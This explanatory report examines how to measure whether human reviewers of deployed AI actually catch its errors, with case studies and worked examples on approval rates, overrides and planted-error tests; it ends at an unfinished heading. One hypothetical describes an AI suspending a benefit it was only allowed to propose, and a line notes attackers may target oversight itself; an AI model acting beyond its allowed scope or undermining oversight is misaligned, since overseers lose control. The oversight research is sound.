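# Measuring whether human oversight of deployed AI catches errors

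## What human overseers of deployed AI do, and what counts as catching an error

Human overseers check what an AI system produces or does while it is in use, and they can step in when something goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report and a driver who watches the road while the car steers itself. Laws and company policies require human oversight for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, on the assumption that a person will catch the system's errors.

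In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of the resulting harms. An office can appoint reviewers, train them and give each a "reject" button without knowing whether they stop one wrong decision in ten or nine.

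A reviewer is a person who checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can approve, change or stop them. The operator is the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for the results. EU law calls this organisation the "deployer", as distinct from the "provider", which develops the system. An external review body, such as an auditor, inspectorate, court or complaints board, is an outside organisation that examines the operator's conduct.

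### Three kinds of overseer

The most familiar kind of overseer approves individual outputs. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which rated suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers saw the rating and then decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on the Checkpoint rehabilitation programme. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation and treats this as a classic case of undue deference. But if HART was usually right, a careful officer would usually agree with it too. To tell whether officers deferred too much, we need to know how they responded to the ratings that were wrong, which an overall rate of agreement doesn't show.

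Other overseers watch a system that acts continuously, rather than accepting or rejecting its proposals. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The driver's task was to notice that the car was not braking and to brake instead, within seconds. The EDPS points out that human judgment helps in such unforeseen situations only if the person has time to react and an interface that supports quick intervention.

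An external review body examines how an operator runs its service rather than monitoring every conversation between a patient and a chatbot, and it mostly helps by getting the operator to make changes. Babylon Health, for example, ran an AI symptom checker as part of a service for patients of Britain's National Health Service. According to the EDPS, the Care Quality Commission, the healthcare regulator, raised concerns about the chatbot's safety in a 2018 report, including cases where it had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

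Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. One person can fill several of these roles. For example, a radiologist who overrides a wrong diagnosis and also reports that the tool keeps making the same mistake has contributed to the first two. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed approving outputs, monitoring a process and examining a case after an affected person objects as forms of oversight. She noted that the EU's AI Act covers only oversight during use by someone able to intervene. The Act therefore doesn't cover an inspector who reads the files a year later.

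### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk category takes in certain systems that control access to essential public services, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains, and Article 14 sets the oversight requirement for that category. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

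- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 26 also requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

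As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published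 one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest.

### Why a person's presence is not performance

The list above concerns what people are able to do, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must find. A caseworker could read the manual, attend a training session on automation bias, know where the override button is, and still approve everything, with every item on the list in place.

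Laux and Ruschemeier read the article more strictly. They argue that because it demands "effective" oversight, effectiveness has to be the legal standard, and an operator or provider cannot meet the duty by issuing a notice. That seems the better reading, since the word "effective" would otherwise add nothing. But a court or regulator that adopted it would need evidence of effectiveness, and Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a hard choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

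What would the caseworker need, beyond a seat and a button? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions, which they hold to be jointly necessary and sufficient:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
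- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull job can prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person actually wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that wins out.

Observers who can only watch lack causal power, as do people with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a right to comment where nobody considers the comments. The External Advisory Group set up by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, was in a similar position in 2020, when Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

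Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the overseer's situation, while Gaube and colleagues define it by the reduction in harm. The two definitions are meant to go together, and ideally they do, because someone who knows that a harm is coming, can stop it, and wants to will usually do so. Real reviewers only partly meet these conditions, though. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees, and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their conditions are therefore most useful for explaining a bad result or predicting one before the system goes live, while finding out how many errors get through requires counting errors.

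### What counts as an error

Measuring whether overseers catch errors requires a definition of an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) covers two kinds of bad output, inaccurate and unfair. An inaccurate output gets a fact, calculation or classification wrong. An unfair output treats people worse on grounds that the law or accepted norms rule out, and an output can be unfair even if every figure in it is correct. Systems that act as well as advise require a third category, unauthorised output, which goes beyond what the operator or the law has allowed the system to do. If an AI is only allowed to propose suspending a benefit but suspends it itself, it has made an error even if the claimant was ineligible.

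Inaccuracy is usually easy to identify, but not in predictions. If HART rates a suspect as low risk and the suspect reoffends, the rating was not necessarily wrong, because some low-risk people reoffend. The prediction is an error if it rests on wrong data or a misapplied rule. Otherwise, the only way to tell whether the ratings are accurate is to compare them with outcomes for many suspects.

It is even harder to say what counts as an error when the standard is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which the provider counts a selection as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The rates are 30% and 40%, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. The operator may reasonably judge the same shortlist fair, since one more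 interview for a woman would have made the two rates equal. EU non-discrimination law doesn't set a fixed percentage that would settle the matter, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics. So a reviewer who approves this shortlist has missed an error by the provider's standard but made a correct decision by the operator's.

Judicial decisions are the extreme case. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that no standard outside legal procedure can establish that a judgment was correct, and that a procedure can be checked only by another procedure, such as an appeal.

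Oversight can be measured, but evaluators need to define an error before they start counting. A workable rule is to count an output as an error if qualified examiners with the full file and enough time would reverse it, and to report separately the cases on which those examiners disagree. Examiners will seldom disagree about whether the system added up someone's income correctly, but they may often disagree about whether a household is in "hardship". A reviewer's apparent misses on hardship are therefore weak evidence of poor reviewing.

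### Hits, misses and the benefits office

Once there is a yardstick, each reviewed output falls into one of four boxes.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The table comes from signal detection theory, which Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes as a framework for understanding decisions based on noisy and imperfect evidence. It is summarised by two rates. The catch rate is hits divided by all wrong outputs that reached review, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all sound outputs that reached review. Both are necessary because a reviewer can raise the catch rate by accepting more false alarms. Someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Reviewers also differ in how much evidence they want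 before they flag something, and Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions shape that judgment. A caseworker who must write a page of justification for every rejection will probably reject less, even if they are just as able to spot errors.

In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system that proposes 100,000 decisions a year to grant, reduce or stop benefits. Caseworkers see every proposal and send back 2,000, of which 500 turn out on closer examination to be real errors.

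So the office has 500 hits and 1,500 false alarms. Its approval rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that pass unchanged, is 98%. A quarter of the cases that caseworkers send back are truly wrong, which a manager might find encouraging or not. But the catch rate is missing, because nobody has examined the other 98,000 proposals again, and the misses are somewhere among them. The possibilities are wide:

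| Real errors among the 100,000 (assumed) | Misses | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 5% | 1.7% |

The false-alarm rate hardly changes across these assumptions, because the great majority of decisions are sound under all of them, but the catch rate varies by a factor of ten. The office can therefore estimate closely from its ordinary records how often caseworkers flag a sound decision, but can learn almost nothing from them about how often caseworkers catch a wrong one. An annual report could truthfully state that caseworkers reviewed every decision and found 500 errors, whether the office catches half its errors or a twentieth of them.

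### The four steps an error must pass

Even if the office learned that its catch rate was 10%, it would not know what to fix. Caseworkers may be skimming, or they may be reading carefully from a screen that leaves out the document containing the problem. It helps to break the path of an error into four steps, each measured only on the errors that got through the previous step.

| Step | Share | In the benefits office |
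|---|---|---|
| The error reaches a reviewer | *s* | Caseworkers see every proposal, so *s* = 1 |
| It is visible in what the reviewer is shown | *v* | A wrong income figure is visible only if the payslip is on the screen |
| The reviewer notices it | *d* | The caseworker compares the payslip with the figure and flags the mismatch |
| Someone corrects it in time | *a* | The office changes the decision before the claimant loses money |

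The share of all AI errors that people catch and also correct before they do harm, the prevention rate, is then

**prevention rate = *s* × *v* × *d* × *a***

and the catch rate, which concerns only errors that reach review and stops at the flag, is

**catch rate = *v* × *d***

The shares can be multiplied because each is conditional on the previous one. For example, *d* is the share noticed among visible errors rather than among all errors. If an office measured *d* on unusually obvious errors, the product would be too high.

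The product falls quickly, so four steps that each work 90% of the time prevent only 66% of errors. It also can never exceed its smallest factor. If a careful expert could find only 40% of the errors from what the screen shows, then *v* is 0.4, and even the most attentive caseworkers will catch at most 40%. Training them would waste money, while adding another document to the screen might help more. If *a* is zero, as it was in effect for Ofqual's advisory group, even good advice prevents no errors.

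The steps match fairly well with the preconditions for oversight that Gaube and colleagues list. Information availability corresponds to *v*. Detecting and interpreting the relevant cues make up *d*. The overseer's capability to act and the feasibility of the intervention both belong to *a*. They don't list *s* separately, but many operators send a person only a sample of cases or only the doubtful ones, and *s* can then be the weakest step.

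The formula ignores luck. A caseworker who occasionally sends back sound cases will also, by chance, send back a few with errors they could not have seen. At a false-alarm rate of around 1.5%, this adds at most about 1.5 percentage points to the catch rate, but where reviewers reject a third of all cases, the catch rate could be badly misleading. The formula also counts all errors equally. An office that catches ninety misspelt addresses but misses ten wrongly stopped payments has a catch rate of 90% even though it missed every serious error, so serious errors need to be counted separately.

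It also fits some overseers better than others. For the driver of a partly automated car, *d* and *a* both depend on the same few seconds, and a hazard noticed too late to brake for has not been prevented. For an inspectorate, *s* is small by design, because inspectors look at a fraction of the operator's work and often arrive after the harm. If their visit leads the operator to fix the AI system, the benefit appears as fewer errors the following year, which this year's prevention rate does not record.

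### Auditors and inspectors as a comparison

People were checking other people's work long before they began checking AI. Financial auditors, safety inspectors, ethics boards, courts and complaints bodies all examine conduct that is mostly sound, with limited time and partial access, and are sometimes paid by the organisation they examine. Their misses can come to light years later, when a company collapses or a victim sues, which gives a record of failure that AI review mostly lacks so far. The comparison is weaker on concealment and volume. An embezzler knows where the auditor will look and arranges the books accordingly, whereas an AI system that misreads a payslip will usually not hide the error and may well misread the next thousand in the same way. Concealment can still be a problem with AI, and Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers can target the oversight arrangements themselves.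 An auditor can spend hours on a single transaction, while the benefits office has to get through about 400 proposals every working day, and the driver in the 2016 crash had no file to read. Evidence from auditing about access, independence and what follows a finding should therefore apply to AI oversight better than evidence about how closely a professional reads a document.

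## Signs that review has become a formality

Finding out how many errors reviewers miss requires paying someone to examine approved cases a second time, so most operators start with what their software already records: how often reviewers approve, how long they take and what reasons they type. Rubber-stamping means approving a case without an examination that could have led to a different decision. It leaves signs in these records, but a careful reviewer whose AI is nearly always right leaves many of the same signs.

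### Why the approval rate cannot reveal the catch rate

Suppose a share π of the outputs that reach review is wrong. Reviewers with catch rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f* rightly flag a share π*h* of all outputs, wrongly flag a share (1 − π)*f*, and approve the rest:

**approval rate = 1 − [π*h* + (1 − π)*f*]**

The benefits office knows only the left-hand side of the equation, 98%. Its 500 hits and 1,500 false alarms make the bracket 0.02 no matter how many errors the caseworkers missed. So *h* could be 10% if the AI made 5,000 errors (π = 0.05), or 100% if it made only 500 (π = 0.005).

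The approval rate becomes more useful once someone has estimated π, the share of proposals that are wrong, by other means. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of cases they flag, so the catch rate is at most the flagged share divided by π. The office flags 2% of proposals, so its catch rate cannot exceed 40% if 5% of proposals are wrong, or 20% if 10% are wrong. The true rate may be far lower, because this limit assumes that every flagged proposal is wrong.

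A low approval rate isn't reassuring either. A reviewer who rejects every third case without looking approves only 67%.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and takes the figure as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. But Anthropic also concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and users who reject 3% would be refusing far more than they need to.

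Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons, and sometimes they prefer a different approach even when nothing is wrong with the plan. They may reject commands less often because they pay little attention to permission prompts, or because commands need changing less often than plans do. Anthropic could test these explanations by comparing approval rates for commands of different risk. If users approve 97% of requests to list files and 97% of requests to delete a database, they are probably not reading the requests.

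The users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because an interpreter can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These settings reduce *s*, the share of errors that reach a reviewer. Some users may have had a good reason, such as working in a disposable test environment where a bad command does little damage, but Anthropic's figures don't separate them from the rest.

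Anthropic published these numbers to explain why an automatic classifier would replace the prompts by default on several of its plans, so it had a motive to present manual approval unfavourably. It also ran a controlled test in which it showed a dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, which provides evidence that usage figures can't.

### A court that almost never refuses

The best-known argument about an approval rate concerns the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides on government requests for secret surveillance, usually without anyone arguing the other side. Critics called the court a rubber stamp because it refused about a dozen of the nearly 34,000 applications it received between 1979 and the end of 2012.

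Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, explained in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2013 that the published statistics counted only final applications. The court's lawyers read a draft first and raise problems with the government, which may then rewrite the application or withdraw it. The court found that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013 had changed substantively because of its questions or actions. Congress later required the federal courts' administrators to publish fuller figures. For 2018 they reported 1,318 applications, of which the court modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 outright, about a quarter in total.

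Walton's answer convincingly rebuts the charge that nobody read the applications. It doesn't show how many faulty ones got through, because a count of changes, like the benefits office's count of 500 errors, doesn't include the total number of errors there were to find. Investigators later found serious errors in applications that the court had approved.

The same accounting problem can arise with AI. A caseworker might correct an income figure and then press "approve", and a system that logs only the final click would record this as agreement. The office should therefore compare the AI's first proposal with the final decision. Strict review can also push the approval rate up over time, because applicants learn what the reviewer won't accept and stop submitting it. Retraining the AI on rejected cases has the same effect.

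### Low override rates

An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject what the AI proposed. If reviewers can only approve or override, the override rate is 100% minus the approval rate, so it has the same weakness. But the log also records who made each override, on which case and in which direction, which can be informative.

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, self-harm and other outcomes. The ratings inform decisions on parole and prison leave. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the justice official Jordi Camps said that about 100 staff validate the algorithm's ratings, and that their own rating matches it in at least 95% of cases.

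That is an official's estimate, given in an interview, and validators can have a good reason to agree with the score besides the tool being right. Psychologists, social workers and other prison staff interview the prisoner and enter the risk factors from which RisCanvi calculates the score, so a validator who agrees with it is partly agreeing with colleagues who know the prisoner.

Still, validators who agree with the tool 95% of the time can have made up for only some of its weaknesses. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit of the algorithm, looked at people released in 2015. Roughly 30% reoffended, and RisCanvi's full assessment would have rated only 19% of those reoffenders as high risk. So about 24 of every 100 people reoffended but would not have been rated high risk. Validators who disagree with the score in 5 of every 100 cases could have raised the rating for at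 most about a fifth of these people, even with perfect foresight.

This comparison is rough. Dribia counted a medium rating as no warning, and it applied a later version of the algorithm to earlier prisoners. A reoffence also doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since some people whose risk really is low reoffend. If Camps's figure is about right, the calculation shows that the validators had little effect on how well the ratings predicted reoffending, but not that they were careless.

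A further check would be to see in which cases validators depart from the official score. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built alternative models for RisCanvi from over 17,500 releases. Models with similar overall accuracy can give the same prisoner different ratings, although in these data they did so much less than in the theoretical worst case. When the ratings differ, the prisoner's rating depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Attentive validators should depart from the official score more often for these prisoners than in clear-cut cases. If they don't, they are probably not weighing the cases individually.

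From 2014 to 2019, Polish public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Overrides were also rare partly because some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited them.

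So the Polish figure doesn't show whether advisers noticed wrong classifications. An adviser may see that a category is wrong but leave it alone because the boss has said to. In the four-step formula this is a failure of *a*, the share of noticed errors that someone corrects, but in the log it looks like a failure of *d*, the share of visible errors that the reviewer notices. Training advisers to spot errors would have done little in an office that forbade them to act on what they found. To tell the two failures apart, an evaluator could ask advisers confidentially which categories they would have changed.

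### Overrides in one direction only

If reviewers almost always change decisions in the same direction, they may be looking for only one kind of error. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 proposals the benefits office sends back are proposals to pay someone. Most of the AI's errors may be payments it shouldn't have proposed, or caseworkers may check payments more closely than refusals because payments cost the office money and refusals cost only the claimant. To find out, the office could have an independent examiner check equal numbers of approved payments and approved refusals and compare the error rates.

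Sometimes reviewers rarely change a system's output because the rules discourage it. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a violent partner will attack again, on a five-level scale from "not appreciable" to "extreme", and police protection depends on the level. Martínez Cristóbal's 2026 article on algorithms in Spanish public administration, drawing on a 2022 external audit by Eticas, reports that officers may raise the level but not lower it, and have changed about 5% of the ratings. Officers who disagree with a rating must also justify themselves in an additional report.

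The one-way rule is defensible, since an underestimate could get a woman killed, while an overestimate mostly wastes police time. But because officers cannot correct ratings that are too high, an overall override rate combines errors they are allowed to fix with errors they are not. The 5% figure is best compared with the number of ratings that were too low.

Martínez Cristóbal adds a reason why overrides may be rare even when they are permitted. An official who wrongly contradicts the system is blamed personally, while one who follows it into a mistake can blame the protocol's limitations. An official may therefore approve a rating that they have examined closely and believe to be wrong.

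### Seconds per decision

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis, and sends mismatches to company doctors for denial. PXDX uses a fixed list rather than machine learning, but the doctors are in much the same position as people who sign off AI output.

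In March 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

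Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Patients then sued, and the two sides set out their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approved a denial. The plaintiffs describe the reviews as superficial rubber-stamping. The judge has dismissed one of their three claims and allowed two to proceed, at least for some of the plaintiffs, but no court has yet ruled on what the doctors did. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

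A second or so is too short for a decision that requires medical judgment. Very short review times could also mean that the decision is easy, since a doctor may need only a glance to see whether a claim has an accepted diagnosis code. But if the decision requires only a match between two codes, the software has already made it and the doctor's signature adds nothing. The plaintiffs rely on a California law that requires licensed physicians to decide whether care is medically necessary.

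Timing data can also mislead for more mundane reasons, which an average review time hides. A reviewer may read twenty files and then submit all twenty decisions in a few seconds, so the log shows a burst of instant approvals. Another may open a case, go to lunch, and appear to have studied it for an hour.

Review times are more useful if evaluators first work out the minimum time a proper check takes. In the benefits office, if even a skilled caseworker needs 40 seconds to open the payslip and compare it with the income figure, any faster approval cannot have included that comparison. The office can check this against its access logs, which record whether anyone opened the payslip. It can also look at whether review time varies with difficulty. A caseworker who spends 50 seconds on both a single pensioner and a household with five incomes is not checking the incomes.

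Very short review times are the strongest of these indicators because they can rule out that the reviewer examined the AI's output, while long times show only that the reviewer could have examined it.

### Identical written reasons

Many systems require reviewers to type a reason, and an auditor can quickly count how many of the reasons are the same. A caseworker who pasted "income verified, decision correct" into 3,000 files may not have verified the incomes, but offices also use standard wording for good reasons. Lawyers may have approved the sentence, and the 3,000 cases may be alike. Cigna argues in the court filing that its denial letters gave specific reasons, including the coverage policy applied. Many claims for the same test will naturally fail under the same policy.

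A better test is whether the reason contains something the reviewer could only have learned from the file. For example, "Payslip of 3 May shows €1,240, matches the proposal" passes, and an auditor can verify it. Another option is to swap the reasons from two cases. If nobody can tell that they were swapped, the reasons weren't specific to those cases.

Specific wording doesn't guarantee good reasoning, though. Cigna refused to pay a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, a reason specific to him. ProPublica observed that it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

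This indicator is also becoming less useful, because reviewers can now use a language model to word the justification for every case differently with little effort. Varied wording therefore no longer suggests careful review, although repetition can still reveal carelessness.

### No change in approvals when the AI gets worse

If the AI starts making more errors, attentive reviewers should flag more cases. The formula gives the size of the effect. When the error share rises by Δπ and reviewers otherwise behave as before, the share of flagged outputs rises by

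**Δπ × (*h* − *f*)**

When the proportion of wrong outputs rises, reviewers who flag at random still flag the same share of outputs, because their catch and false-alarm rates are equal. For other reviewers, the increase in the flagged share depends on how well they distinguish wrong outputs from sound ones. This indicator is more informative than the others because changes in the approval rate can reveal that ability even though the rate itself can't.

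Two versions of the benefits office could both have an error share of 5% and an approval rate of 98%. In the careful office, caseworkers catch 40% of errors and never flag sound proposals. In the careless office, they catch 10% of errors and flag 1.6% of sound proposals. Then a software update causes the AI to misread some payslips, and the error share rises to 9%.

| | Careful office | Careless office |
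|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the update | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Flagged after the update | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Approval rate after the update | 96.4% | 97.7% |

The update reveals a difference between the two offices that wasn't visible before. With about 8,300 proposals a month, the careful office now flags roughly 130 more cases than before, and the careless office about 28 more. An increase of 28 could easily be chance in a single month, so a flat flag rate means little without several months of data.

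The rate at which caseworkers send cases back can also stay flat for innocent reasons when the AI gets worse. The screen may not show the evidence needed to spot the new errors, so even excellent reviewers would miss them. Caseworkers may already be sending back as many cases as the next team can handle. Or the AI may have got worse only on a rare type of case. The office can check a sample of the new errors to see whether the evidence was on the screen. If a payslip was there and plainly contradicted the AI's proposal, missing evidence doesn't explain why the reviewer accepted it.

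The method also requires knowing, independently of the reviewers, how much worse the AI got. Developers can measure this by running the old and new versions on cases with known answers.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS summarises, came close to testing whether reviewers follow an AI less when its recommendations are worse. In its experiments, 1,400 hiring and lending professionals received recommendations from one of two AI systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not. The study found no tendency for them to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. The systems differed in fairness rather than accuracy, and professionals may disagree about what is fair. But an overseer whose task was to stop discriminatory recommendations should have followed the biased system less often.

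### When the law treats a human decision as automated

Courts and regulators have had to decide when a human's part in a decision is too slight to count. The main reason in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Operators can avoid the restriction by having a human take part, which gives them a motive to add a person just for show.

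The EU's data-protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automatic profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office adds that decisions may also count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Under that approach, a high agreement rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, but the operator must have better evidence than that rate to show that the reviews are genuine.

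In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, and a lower court had accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court found that the human part in the decisions was not much more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the bank often couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA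 would have had no duty to.

The ruling makes it harder for operators to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on decisions. Before the ruling, the law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 had "a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, whose results are not binding. The ruling may not directly help Catalan prisoners, since a separate EU directive governs data processing for carrying out criminal penalties. The EDPS goes further and recommends, as good practice, that operators presume a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

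None of these tests measures how many errors the human catches. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this would be difficult in court, because proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. Authority, competence and access to the data are easier to establish. But a bank employee who has all three and spends ten minutes on each application could still miss most of the wrong scores. And a bank could "draw strongly" on a score because its staff had checked many scores and found them reliable. The legal tests are useful for identifying a reviewer who has no real part in the decision, but passing them is weak evidence that the reviewer is good at catching errors.

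### Audit as ritual, and quotas for overrides

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a similar problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), which examined the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could rarely inspect the work itself in any depth, and increasingly inspected the organisation's own systems of control instead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an audit was any good, so an audit could reassure them without finding much.

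Power described two ways organisations respond to auditing, which he called decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, a department produces the paperwork auditors want while the real work carries on as before. In colonisation, people reorganise their work around what an auditor can see, and the unmeasured parts of the job suffer. When an audit fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

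Power explains how review can become a formality without anyone intending it. He doesn't establish how often this happens, because he was interpreting institutions rather than counting missed errors. Even a ritual audit may deter some people from cheating, but that defence is weaker for AI oversight, because nothing deters an AI from misreading payslips.

Suppose the AI makes 5,000 errors a year, and the director of the benefits office, after reading about rubber-stamping, orders caseworkers to send back at least 5% of proposals. The caseworkers have no more time than before, so they keep sending back the usual 2,000 cases and pick another 3,000 more or less at random.

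| | Before the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals sent back | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Real errors among them | 500 | 638 |
| False alarms | 1,500 | 4,362 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 10% | 12.8% |

The approval rate now looks healthier, but the catch rate has barely improved, and nearly 3,000 more people with sound decisions have to wait while someone looks at their case again. The approval rate also no longer helps the office notice a change in the AI's accuracy, because caseworkers will send back 5% of cases however many errors it makes. Speed targets cause the opposite problem by discouraging careful review. The EDPS reports that in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review, under performance targets that put volume before accuracy.

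Reviewers can make unhelpful overrides without any quota. US federal probation officers may override the ratings of a risk-assessment instrument when they decide how to supervise someone. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020) that these overrides did not improve prediction, although the officers were evidently exercising their own judgment rather than rubber-stamping the ratings.

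An office that wants a metric could have a second examiner review the overrides and record the share that were justified. In the example, that share falls from 25% to 13% when the quota is introduced, which would show the office that most of the extra overrides were made just to meet the quota. Caseworkers could raise the share again by sending back only the most obvious errors, so there is good reason not to make it a target too.

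## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Approval rates, review times and typed reasons don't show how many errors there were to find. To measure how many reviewers catch, an operator can have a tester slip known errors, called planted errors, into the normal flow of cases. The tester knows how many there are and where, so the share that reviewers flag is a catch rate for errors of that kind.

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a picture of a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and notifies screeners who spot it that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

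### How to run a test

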